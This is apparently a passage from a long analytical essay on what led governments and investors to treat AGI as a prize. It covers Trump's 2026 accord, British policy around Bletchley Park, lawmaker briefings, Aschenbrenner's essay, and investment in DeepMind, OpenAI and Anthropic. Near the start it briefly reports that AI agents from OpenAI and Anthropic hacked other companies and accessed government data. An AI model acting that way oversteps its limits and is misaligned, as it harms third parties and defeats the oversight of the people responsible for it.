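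"Super Intelligence" had become Trump's name for all AI, so the name doesn't show that the government was preoccupied with superintelligence. He had wanted a new name since at least July 2025, when he said he disliked the word "artificial", as Firstpost's *'It's pure genius': Trump wants to rename 'artificial intelligence' because* (2025) reports.

Safety failures were the most immediate cause of the accord. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their agents had hacked other companies, and the news site Nextgov reported that OpenAI's agents had also accessed data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as Washington's response to the most alarming run of such failures yet.

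The midterm elections were also five weeks away. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) cites a poll from that month in which 73 percent of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good. Voters in both parties also objected to new data centers near their homes. But Trump listened to the companies as well. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. A voluntary agreement let Trump respond to the public without imposing much on the industry.

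Advocates may deserve some credit for the accord's content, since they had been asking for outside audits for years. Amodei, the most prominent executive in favor of slowing down, signed the accord and called it "a start". But Trump probably wouldn't have called the meeting because of advocates alone.

At the same event, Trump said that the race with China would have a winner and a loser and no "second place". Washington and Beijing had agreed the week before to set up a channel for AI incidents, but Trump did not want much more cooperation because the United States was ahead. Although his words would fit level 4, his policies fit level 2. He left the most capable models with competing private companies, and in December 2025 he had agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue. He would probably not have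 allowed China to buy the means to build AGI if he had expected the first AGI to settle the contest permanently.

### How far releases and lobbying could have taken governments

Model releases and company lobbying would easily have been enough for level 2. The United States had reached that level before ChatGPT, and the UAE could reach it through money and ambition. The new models added urgency and gave presidents and central bankers a reason to deal with AI themselves.

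They would probably have been enough for level 3 as well, given that the labs existed. Labs that say they are building AGI, and then produce models like GPT-4 and Mythos, make it natural for some officials to plan for it. The Pentagon committee that Congress required in 2025 could have come about this way. But advocates helped create some of those labs and worked with some of the officials who took AGI most seriously, so this history doesn't clearly show what would have happened without advocates.

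The US government has not clearly reached level 4, even with the combined influence of releases, lobbying and advocates. Releases may even weaken the case for it. DeepSeek matched o1 in about four months, and OpenAI had a competitor to Mythos within weeks. An official who learned about AI only from watching new models would see leads disappear repeatedly, as Sacks did.

Anyone who believes in the prize therefore has to rely on an argument that AI will start improving itself so fast that the old pattern breaks. The game Intelligence Rising presents one such argument. Time's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a session in Paris in which former officials, academics and AI researchers played the governments of rival powers. Both the American and the Chinese teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring unimaginable power and riches. An hour in, the American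 team had cut off all chip exports to China, and the moderator was warning of a higher risk that China would invade Taiwan. Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which Tallinn co-founded, helped design the game to show how dangerous a race would be.

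## What advocates added: experiments and the British case

A game like Intelligence Rising shows what former officials may do once they believe AGI is a prize. It has no comparison group that plays without that belief, so it can't show how much difference an advocate's message makes. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff came closer to measuring this with an experiment on American state legislators.

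### Emails to 7,300 legislators

In late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT, Schiff and Schiff worked with a nonpartisan AI think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 state legislators in the United States. Each legislator received one of six randomly chosen messages. Some told a story about AI, some offered expert information with a fact sheet, and the control messages gave only background on the think tank. The messages emphasized either technological competition or ethics. *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024) mentions a story about growing competition between the United States and China, and another about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition. Schiff and Schiff counted a legislator as engaged if someone clicked on the material, or registered for or attended a webinar that December.

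Schiff and Schiff found that expert information increased legislators' engagement by 28 percent compared with the control, and stories increased it by 34 percent. Ethical messages worked as well as economic ones with legislators from both parties. Legislators in states with no AI laws yet were more likely to respond. The simple timing model would predict this, since a message should matter most where other sources are scarce.

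The ethics result bears on Karnofsky's worry that listeners remember AI's power and forget its danger. Legislators were at least as willing to click on a story about harm as on one about rivalry with China, but nobody measured what they remembered afterward.

Clicking on a link is also a much smaller step than adopting a policy, and the percentages may represent few people. If 3 percent of the control group had clicked, for example, a 34 percent increase would raise that to 4 percent, or about 25 extra legislators out of 2,400. The control group heard from the same think tank, so the experiment compares one message with another rather than with no message. None of the messages was about AGI, and they went out when AI was a minor subject in most state capitals. In 2026, legislators in 48 states introduced 1,346 bills on AI, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap*,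 so a similar email would now have more competition for legislators' attention.

An experiment on subjects other than AGI suggests that meetings can affect what legislators do. In the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, the political scientist Adam Zelizer describes briefing about 75 legislators in a Southern state, each on four real bills chosen at random from a set of 16. Legislators became more likely to cosponsor the bills he had briefed them on. But he was working for a caucus inside the legislature, which probably made him easier to trust than an outsider presenting a theory about superintelligence.

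### What officials believed before and after ChatGPT

For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county, city and township officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later.

| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
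| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall impact by 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letter calling for a pause all came out between the two surveys, and the extinction statement came out during the second. Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out influences other than ChatGPT. The officials became more worried, and about a quarter of them had no opinion on whether AI would make war between great powers more likely. Local officials such as county commissioners have no way to race for AGI, so the survey isn't evidence of whether the same news would make a defense minister want to.

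Members of Congress could support an AGI race with China. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a LessWrong post, used one AI model to collect every member's public statements and another to score them. The method is noisy, and the first model found no substantial statements from 151 members. The writer judged that roughly 20 members took AGI seriously. Of the 21 listed, seven seemed concerned only or mainly with beating China. Some of the scores look generous, since one of the seven had only compared AI's importance to the dollar's role as the world's reserve currency.

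The quotations contain hints about where members got their ideas. Representative Debbie Wasserman Schultz referred to experts who helped create AI and now consider it an existential threat, and Representative Don Beyer mentioned Hinton. The seven who wanted to win a race talked about China. So warnings show up in the quotations from members who worry about AI's dangers, but not in those from members who want to get there first. This is weak evidence, because the listener in Karnofsky's story would not cite the warning either.

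Schiff (2022), in *Setting the Agenda for AI*, found something similar in federal policy before ChatGPT. Social and ethical concerns got more attention than one might expect. But policymakers partly absorbed them into concerns about innovation and competition with other countries, so warnings about AI can apparently become another reason to try to lead in it.

### Britain changes its mind

Britain in 2023 is the strongest evidence that advocates influenced a major government. The government's position changed within a few months, and several people involved have described why.

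| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| March | OpenAI releases GPT-4, advocates call for a pause, and the British government publishes a "pro-innovation" white paper on AI |
| April | Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, warns in the *Financial Times* about a race to "God-like AI" |
| May | Prime Minister Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction |
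| June | Sunak announces a summit on AI safety, and Hogarth becomes chair of a new government AI taskforce |
| October | Sunak warns that humanity could lose control of a superintelligence |
| November | Governments and labs meet at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce becomes the AI Safety Institute |

The March white paper briefly dismissed existential risk as "high impact, low probability". *Sunak sounds the alarm on AI* (Heale, 2023) reports that by October 26 Sunak was talking about "losing control of AI completely" to a superintelligence and about possible extinction. The white paper is unusually useful evidence because it shows what the government planned to do before advocates had much of its attention. ChatGPT had been available for four months, and officials still treated extinction as a minor concern. But they must have written most of the paper before they saw GPT-4, so it doesn't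 show how they would have reacted to that model without advocates.

The one-sentence extinction statement said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 scientists and industry leaders signed it, according to Hayward's *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI* (2023). *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) lists Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the signatories, and reports that 70 percent of American voters in a July 2023 poll agreed with the statement. Sunak responded that he was looking "very carefully" at such risks. When he announced the summit soon afterward, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023).

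### Advocates, labs or GPT-4

Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who chaired a government research agency, helped organize the summit. In 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out, the OpenAI investor Reid Hoffman showed him an early version of the technology. Clifford arranged for Sunak, who was about to become prime minister, to meet Altman and see a demonstration. Sunak was impressed but did not immediately understand the implications, even with the head of the lab there to explain them. This counts against the idea that a jump in capability is enough to make its importance obvious.

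In evidence to the UK Parliament, Clifford explained the summit's timing without mentioning advocates. He cited extraordinary investment, powerful systems such as ChatGPT that anyone could use, and an "inflection point" in the technology. He had some reason to present the summit to legislators as a response to events rather than lobbying. But London Futurists' *Preparing for Bletchley Park* also describes GPT-4 as the shock that led people who had said little about AI's future to speak up.

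In ChinaTalk's *Matt Clifford*, Clifford gives some of the credit to DeepMind, because its London base gave politicians access to Hassabis and his team. He also credits Sunak's belief that time to act was limited and that Britain was small enough to act quickly. Hassabis briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the New Statesman (2026). Labs could therefore have told Sunak about the risk of extinction even if nobody had organized a statement.

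Advocates were close to the government too. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic and in Conjecture, an AI safety company. Three of the first four organizations to partner with his taskforce, including the Center for AI Safety, had received money from effective altruist donors. Two think tanks concerned with extreme risks helped people from DeepMind and OpenAI write a paper on regulating frontier models, and one of the think tanks presented it to Sunak's advisers. The government denied that effective altruists had shaped its policy. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies as an effective altruist, said groups like his had been petitioning the government for years. He wasn't sure they had become any better at it and thought instead that the world had "gotten worse."

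Belfield's remark is believable because advocates usually have reason to overstate their influence. It suggests that GPT-4 and ChatGPT created an opportunity for proposals that advocates had already prepared. The labs provided access and authority. The Center for AI Safety wrote the sentence about extinction, but it probably alarmed ministers because of who had signed it. Without the advocates, Sunak might well have held an AI event in 2023, but it would more likely have been about investment.

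Comparing Britain with countries that had less contact with advocates supports this. In May 2023 Japan, as chair of the Group of Seven, led the launch of a joint process on generative AI. It reacted to the new models in the same months as Britain, but extinction was not the main theme of the process. In February 2025 France hosted a later summit in the series that began at Bletchley. President Emmanuel Macron called it the AI Action Summit and used it to announce €109 billion of investment. Advocates seem to have had little effect on when these governments noticed AI, but rather more on what Britain talked about. The comparison isn't clean, because France had a promising lab, Mistral, to promote, and Britain's advocates were concentrated in Oxford, Cambridge and London, near the officials they wanted to reach.

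### Safety work or racing

Britain's taskforce began with £100 million and a plan to build the country's own AI capability. At Chatham House, a government speaker said it would "drive UK capabilities" and make Britain a standard-bearer for safe development. After Hogarth arrived, the taskforce concentrated on safety. TIME reports that Clifford had helped design it on the model of Britain's COVID-19 vaccine taskforce, partly because governments had no established way to talk to OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, by November the taskforce had the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models.

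Here advocates helped turn a capability program into a safety program, nearly the opposite of what Karnofsky feared. The summit's results were also about safety. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* (2023) lists an agreement on government testing of models, an international advisory panel and a Bengio-led report on the state of the science. Labs agreed to give governments deeper access to their models, though binding regulation was not among the summit's goals, according to Quartz's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*.

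The British case is still a weak test of whether warnings cause races. Britain had no realistic prospect of beating the United States to AGI, and its one frontier lab belonged to Google. But Britain could spread the warnings to countries with better prospects. *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) describes Sunak urging other governments to accept that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", which in effect made a state an advocate. Clifford was surprised by how few countries other than the United States and China had considered what AI would do to them, so some delegations may have learned a good deal at Bletchley. There is no sign that any of their governments started an AGI project as a result.

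Economic interest soon returned. In November 2024, with ministers facing budget cuts, the science minister introduced Hassabis as a guest at a meeting of Keir Starmer's cabinet. The New Statesman dates the new government's commitment to AI to that meeting. Hassabis, a lab head who had advised Starmer's predecessor on extinction risk a year earlier, was now helping to interest the cabinet in AI.

### What ControlAI found when it asked

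The campaign group ControlAI has since briefed British parliamentarians one at a time. Its policy adviser Leticia García Martínez met more than 70 of them between late 2024 and May 2025. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (García Martínez, 2025) estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer thought ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes.

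Two years after ChatGPT's release, then, most of these legislators had not learned from it that AGI might be near, let alone that it might be worth competing for. A campaigner has an interest in finding that people need briefing, but the chicken recipes are hard to reconcile with the premise that people learn the same thing from capability jumps as from advocates.

A third of the lawmakers García Martínez had met by May 2025 agreed to support a statement that mentions extinction and calls for binding regulation. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, the campaign had 125 supporters by May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff had recruited them in 16 months, and roughly half of the politicians they met who were not already supporters signed afterwards. Zero Hour, a climate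 campaign that asked for a similar commitment on a much more familiar issue, took about five and a half years to get 246 supporters. The group behind lgonza's assessment works with ControlAI and acknowledges this as a conflict of interest. In *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez also concedes that sexualized deepfakes and the visible pace of AI helped.

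When García Martínez said that AI could cause extinction, legislators wanted to know how, and a lobbyist's word carried little weight. The 2023 statement worked better because Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed it. When some objected that the executives were exaggerating to attract investment, García Martínez pointed to Hinton, who had left Google to speak freely. Advocates and labs depended on each other here, since few legislators had absorbed the executives' warnings until someone showed them the list of signatories.

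The supporters asked for limits on superintelligence, not for a British project to build it. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill, drafted by ControlAI, to prevent its development, but Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. The other half listened but didn't sign, and nobody has recorded what they took away. These people might have remembered only that AI will be powerful. Ministers were also hearing mostly from other people. Over about the same period, lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings on AI with industry and about one with ControlAI.

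### An essay that asked for a race

*Situational Awareness*, which Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, did tell a government that AGI was a prize. Aschenbrenner estimated that the computing power used to train leading models was growing roughly threefold a year and that better algorithms were contributing a similar gain. Together, these made about a tenfold increase each year, or 10,000-fold in four years. He added gains from giving models tools and time to think, and expected 2023 to 2027 to bring another jump as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4.

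He argued that superintelligence would follow soon afterward. He also argued that American labs were guarding their secrets so badly that China could steal them, so the United States had to secure the labs, preserve its lead and bring the work under a government project before the end of the decade. Safety was part of his case for winning, because a comfortable lead would leave time to make superintelligence safe.

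Aschenbrenner was a lab insider, an investor and a member of the safety community. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI, and by the time the essay appeared he had also started an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if people believed him. His ties to the safety community included a job at Bankman-Fried's charitable fund and, according to a comment by Habryka in the forum thread under Larks's post, mentoring from Karnofsky. On this evidence he counts as an advocate, since he was warning officials about AGI's importance in the community's own terms. His time at OpenAI probably explains why outsiders listened.

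The forecasts owed a lot to the effective altruism community, but the call for an arms race was largely his own. A commenter in the same thread wondered whether any earlier work in effective altruism had argued for one, since most people in the community seemed to oppose risking a great power war.

The essay had influential readers, but its effect on policy is hard to find. Ivanka Trump, who held no office at the time, recommended it online, and one commenter thought this might matter more than the congressional commission's proposal that November. In May 2026, Dubach's *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* checked the essay's claims and found that most of the technical forecasts had come true or were on course, but most of the political recommendations had not been adopted. The labs had not merged, Congress had not provided trillions of dollars, and Washington had loosened export controls.

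One reader who understood the essay but disagreed with it had more influence on policy than most. Hyperdimensional's *Questions Unasked and Unanswered* asks how sensible a Manhattan Project for electricity or computers would have been, and leans against using nuclear weapons as a guide to AGI. Dean Ball, who wrote it, later joined the White House and helped draft the 2025 AI Action Plan, which aimed for the largest AI ecosystem instead of a single project.

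### The content of attention

Britain is the main evidence that advocates changed what governments thought about AGI, even if they barely changed when governments recognized its importance. The same models reached London, Paris and Tokyo at the same time, but only the British prime minister made extinction a central theme. A white paper shows the official view shortly before, and the taskforce's shift from capability to safety shows that spending changed along with the rhetoric. In Washington, the essay gave people who already wanted to beat China a detailed reason to think that AGI would decide the contest.

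Defenders of the default-response argument can answer that labs were delivering the same message. Hassabis, Altman and Amodei talked to Sunak directly, and the extinction statement would have been much easier to ignore without their names. Defenders can also argue that the new ideas didn't last or didn't matter, since Britain soon went back to focusing on growth and the US government has not started Aschenbrenner's project. Critics who blame advocates for a race also have to explain why the government that advocates influenced most set up a testing institute.

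The point about the testing institute is good and makes Britain poor evidence for the critics. The point about labs is weaker, because OpenAI and Anthropic got much of their language from the same community that wrote the statement. Without help from advocates, Hassabis could still have told Sunak that AI might be dangerous, but a warning from one company would have been easier to dismiss as marketing than one that Hinton and Bengio had also signed.

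## What convinced investors that AGI could pay

Investors' purchases, and what they wrote to each other beforehand, are fairly good evidence of what they believed about AGI, because they can lose a great deal of money by acting on a mistaken belief. A minister can call AGI the most important technology in history and lose nothing if it never arrives.

There are two main arguments for investing in a frontier lab. One is that useful models will earn ordinary revenue from subscriptions and business customers, which could happen even if nobody ever builds AGI. The other is that the lab has a small chance of building AGI, which would be worth so much that even a small chance justifies a large investment.

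If AGI would bring a lab's owners $10 trillion, a 1 percent chance of achieving it would be worth $100 billion, before allowing for delay and risk. This estimate depends heavily on the probability, which nobody knows how to measure.

| Chance of the $10 trillion gain | Expected value | Value today if the gain is 15 years away, discounted at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1 trillion | $239 billion |
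| 1% | $100 billion | $24 billion |
| 0.1% | $10 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 0.01% | $1 billion | $240 million |

The 1 percent is a product of several guesses. An investor might assume a 20 percent chance that AGI arrives in time, a 20 percent chance that this lab builds it, and a 25 percent chance that the owners keep the profits, which multiply to 1 percent. Halving each guess cuts the product to an eighth, and the $100 billion to $12.5 billion. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) puts the chance of transformative AGI from any lab by 2043 below 1 percent. But it also suggests that AGI could raise world output, then about $100 trillion a year, tenfold or more. A $10 trillion gain is small by that standard, and an investor can always offset a lower probability by assuming a larger gain.

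A warning about AGI could attract investment. Suppose an advocate persuades an investor that AGI is ten times as likely as the investor had thought, and that it has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone. An investor who cares only about expected profit would then value an AGI lab nine times as highly as before, because the risk reduces the tenfold gain by only a tenth.

### Google buys DeepMind

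Google bought DeepMind, which openly wanted to build AGI, for $500 million in 2014, according to *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT, says the A.I. future is both* (Bove, 2023). If DeepMind had a 1 percent chance of success, AGI would have had to be worth only $50 billion to justify that price. But Google had reasons to buy DeepMind that didn't depend on AGI. AlexNet had set off a race to hire AI researchers two years earlier, and Google could use better machine learning in its search engine almost at once.

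The best evidence of how much AGI mattered is that Facebook bid more than Google for DeepMind, even though Zuckerberg did not seem to think AI was more important than 3D printing. The price therefore did not depend on belief in AGI. Hassabis turned Facebook down because of Zuckerberg's view, so belief in AGI did affect who bought the company. Google's co-founder Larry Page took advanced AI seriously but dismissed the safety community's worries. Advocates therefore mattered mainly because Thiel's early money had helped DeepMind survive long enough for Google to buy it.

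### Microsoft hears about AGI and is not impressed

The best record of an investor's thinking comes from Microsoft, because its executives' emails became public through the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google and Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. In the second case, which went to trial in spring 2026, Musk accused OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission for which he had given it $38 million.

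Microsoft had been selling OpenAI computing power at a discount since 2016, charging $10 million for $60 million worth. In August 2017 Altman asked for about $300 million worth at list prices, to work on a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) describes the argument that followed inside Microsoft. In January 2018 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that he could not tell what research OpenAI was doing or how it would help Microsoft. He added that Musk was telling everyone OpenAI was on the verge of big AGI breakthroughs.

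His colleagues doubted it. Harry Shum had visited OpenAI about a year earlier and seen no immediate breakthrough. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, was "highly skeptical of an imminent breakthrough in AGI", PC Gamer reports. The Xbox team liked the idea of using OpenAI's methods in games, but would not cover the extra $35 million to $50 million. The executives worried more that OpenAI might move to Amazon, and Scott feared that it would "storm off to Amazon in a huff", according to Channels TV's *Microsoft Boss To Testify On His Role In OpenAI’s Founding* (2026).

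Musk, who had recommended Bostrom's book and warned about AI for years, conveyed the AGI argument to the head of one of the world's richest companies. The company could easily afford to act on it but did not, and OpenAI soon took its computing business to Google. This episode comes close to a test of the AGI argument on a real investor.

### Returns limited to 100 times the investment

OpenAI needed investors who would accept strange terms. In March 2019 it announced a "capped-profit" company controlled by its nonprofit (OpenAI 2019). The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would own anything above that. Investors had to agree that the mission came before their returns. To avoid a race, OpenAI might merge with another project that shared its values, and investors might then get nothing. OpenAI hoped to work out how to produce a return "only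 once we've created safe AGI".

Anyone who took that last statement literally could not count on ordinary revenue. An investment that paid 100 times its cost if OpenAI built AGI, and nothing otherwise, would break even at a 1 percent chance of success, or about 4 percent with a 15-year wait and a 10 percent discount rate. So the first investors had to give AGI some chance, or expect OpenAI to start selling something sooner than it said it would, as it later did. They included Khosla Ventures, a venture capital firm, and Reid Hoffman's charitable foundation, which may not have been investing mainly for profit. Hoffman already sat on OpenAI's board, alongside Karnofsky.

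OpenAI's cap on investor returns is better evidence of what its founders believed than of what its investors believed. *How OpenAI, Founded to Keep Powerful A.I. Out of Corporate Hands* (Kahn, 2019) reports OpenAI's view that AGI was certain to be worth many times the cap. An investor who thought AGI was impossible gave up almost nothing by accepting a cap of 100 times, since ordinary software companies almost never return that much. Later investors negotiated their own caps, and Altman said in 2021 that the cap was in "single digits now", according to *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. At a cap of nine times, an all-or-nothing investment needs at least an 11 percent chance of success to break even, so nobody would accept that cap for a 1 percent chance.

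### Why Microsoft changed its mind

On June 12, 2019, Scott emailed Nadella and Bill Gates to explain why he now took OpenAI seriously. In the email, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Scott, 2019), he admitted that it had been a mistake to be dismissive while OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain were competing to produce the most impressive "game-playing stunt". He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

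Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Microsoft had Google's design to work from but still needed about six months to train its own version, because its computing systems weren't good enough. By then Google had had a year to put the model into products and move on to bigger ones. Google Search had just improved by 10 percentage points on one measure of how well it answered questions, and Gmail's auto-complete was getting "scarily good". Scott was "very, very worried", and thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. The same day, Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, as a good explanation of why he wanted the deal.

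The unredacted text never mentions AGI, but most of the public version is redacted, so Scott may have discussed AGI in the redacted parts. A memo to Microsoft's board that month gives similar reasons. According to the technology news site GeekWire, Scott and Hood asked for $1 billion because Google had pulled ahead and Microsoft lacked the experience and talent to catch up safely by itself. They also wanted a customer that would push Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, hard enough to show what it needed to build.

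The contract also suggests that AGI was not Microsoft's main reason for investing. Kahn reported that Microsoft became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology "short of A.G.I." Microsoft's stake might still have become more valuable if OpenAI had built AGI, but if Microsoft had been investing mainly for AGI, it would probably have fought harder for the right to sell it. Microsoft was also likely to get some of the $1 billion back as payments for cloud computing.

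Nadella has since described the investment as a gamble on an important field. He says Gates told him he would "burn this billion dollars", and that he never expected a hundredfold return himself (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says Bill Gates told him his big bet*). Memories of successful investments are not very reliable, but the documents from 2019 match his account.

Belief in AGI still affected Microsoft indirectly. Scott wrote that the scale of the three labs' ambition was driving everything from their data centers to their chips, and OpenAI and DeepMind aimed to build AGI. In March 2018 he had wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew about its commercial plans, because he couldn't imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather machine learning talent so that it could "go build a closed, for-profit thing on its back". Whatever the donors wanted, they had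 paid to assemble the team that Microsoft later needed.

Nadella testified that nobody else had been willing to fund OpenAI. That was an exaggeration, since Khosla Ventures and Hoffman's foundation had already invested. But a lab that wanted billions of dollars' worth of computing power had few potential backers, and Microsoft happened to be worried about Google when OpenAI needed one.

### Bigger models, then customers

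Research published in 2020 gave investors a better idea of what their money would buy. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a team at OpenAI found that a language model's error in predicting text fell smoothly as its builders added computing power, data and parameters. Over a very wide range, each tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error by roughly 11 percent. Several of the researchers, including Dario Amodei, later founded Anthropic. Later in 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, which had about 500 times as many parameters as BERT-large and which OpenAI trained on a supercomputer it had built with Microsoft.

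A curve like this makes research look a little more like construction, where spending more produces a fairly predictable result. It doesn't show what customers will pay for lower error or whether further progress along it will ever lead to AGI, so it supported both arguments for investing.

Microsoft invested another $2 billion in OpenAI in 2021, according to Quartz (2026), and by April 2022 it was preparing to invest $10 billion more. In an email that month, reported by GeekWire, Nadella said he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had relied on Microsoft for its personal computers' operating system, and Microsoft ended up with much of the profit.) ChatGPT came out seven months after the email, so its popularity cannot have first persuaded Microsoft to make its largest investment.

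ChatGPT certainly helped convince the other investors. It attracted a million users within days, and the new deals valued OpenAI at just under $29 billion. In January 2023 Microsoft's president sent the board a memo about the expected return. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) puts that return at $92 billion on about $13 billion invested, or roughly seven times the money. That would be an excellent return, but it is one investors hope for from a successful technology company. Nadella pointed out in court that the return could just as easily have been zero.

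The same month, Altman made the other argument to venture capitalists in San Francisco. He told them that the good case for AI was so good that "you sound like a crazy person talking about it", and that the worst case was "lights-out for all of us". The safety community's two claims, that AI could be enormously powerful and that it could kill everyone, had become part of how a lab presented itself to investors. It is hard to tell from the price whether they believed him, because a valuation of $29 billion could reflect either a 0.3 percent chance of $10 trillion or the prospects of a promising software company.

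Later investors also had strategic reasons. When Apple and Nvidia were reportedly considering an investment in OpenAI, Fortune (2024) judged that some of the technology companies involved mostly wanted to stay close to OpenAI and secure access to its technology. They must have known that OpenAI aimed to build AGI. That spring, according to Fortune, Altman had told Stanford students he didn't care whether OpenAI burned $500 million, $5 billion or $50 billion a year, because "we're making AGI".

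GeekWire cites an estimate that Microsoft took in more than $30 billion from business related to OpenAI between 2023 and 2025. But a Microsoft executive testified that the company's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centers, would exceed $100 billion by June 2026. Most of Microsoft's profit so far is the unrealized gain on its stake in OpenAI, which was worth about $228 billion in May 2026.

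### Data centers and the fear of building too little

The largest sums have gone into data centers. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) adds up capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Compared with US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
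| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 (forecast) | $755 billion | 2.4% |
| 2027 (estimate) | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Spending in the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s peaked at about 1.5 percent of GDP. The table includes spending on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, and some spending outside the United States, but most of the increase since 2023 is for AI.

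Wachter and Wachter asked what the companies would have to believe for their spending to make sense. In their model, a company keeps adding capital until the last dollar just pays for itself. If AI makes that capital more productive, the company wants more of it, so economists can work backward from the spending to the improvement the company expects. They found that the spending through 2027 would pay if productivity in the AI sector rose by a factor of about 2.7. That alone would add about 5 percentage points to total economic growth by 2030. They also included more dramatic scenarios to match the industry's own forecasts. These add as much as 58 points, but they require further productivity jumps of the same size.

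So the companies need to expect a very valuable technology, but not necessarily AGI. But the method assumes that they are investing sensibly. If they are spending only because they fear one another, their spending is weaker evidence of what they think AI can do.

Executives have defended the spending by arguing that building too little is the greater risk. Sundar Pichai of Google said so on an earnings call in July 2024, and added that the company could find other uses for the equipment. His argument doesn't depend on AGI. In September 2025, Zuckerberg argued instead that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that being unprepared if superintelligence arrived early would be worse. If missing out on superintelligence would cost Meta $10 trillion, a 2 percent chance of its arriving early would be enough to justify wasting $200 billion. Zuckerberg had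 earlier not thought AI more important than 3D printing, but he was now using something very like the AGI argument, and Meta was by then competing with labs that had been making it for years.

### Anthropic sells its shares

Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026. *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion, and that a 17 percent rise on the first day brought its value to roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering was about 650 times the $124 million that Anthropic's first investors, mostly people worried about AI, had invested in 2021.

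At that valuation, an investor who values companies at 25 times annual profit would need to expect Anthropic to earn $70 billion a year. A few of the largest technology companies already earn that much, so a buyer could pay the price without believing in AGI. Another buyer could pay it for a 17.5 percent chance that the company will be worth $10 trillion.

In its amended S-1, the securities filing for the sale, Anthropic wrote on November 10 that it had met the threshold in its own safety policy for AI that speeds up AI progress. It said this was "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. Anthropic was telling prospective shareholders that it expected an early form of the self-improving AI that Yudkowsky and his readers had been discussing on mailing lists 25 years earlier. Investors could take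 this as a warning or as a reason to buy.

### What the bond market seems to think

Interest rates may show more clearly than share prices whether investors expect AGI, since share prices also respond to ordinary profits. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) starts from the observation that people who expect to be either much richer or dead in 20 years have little reason to save now. They want to spend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates to get their money.

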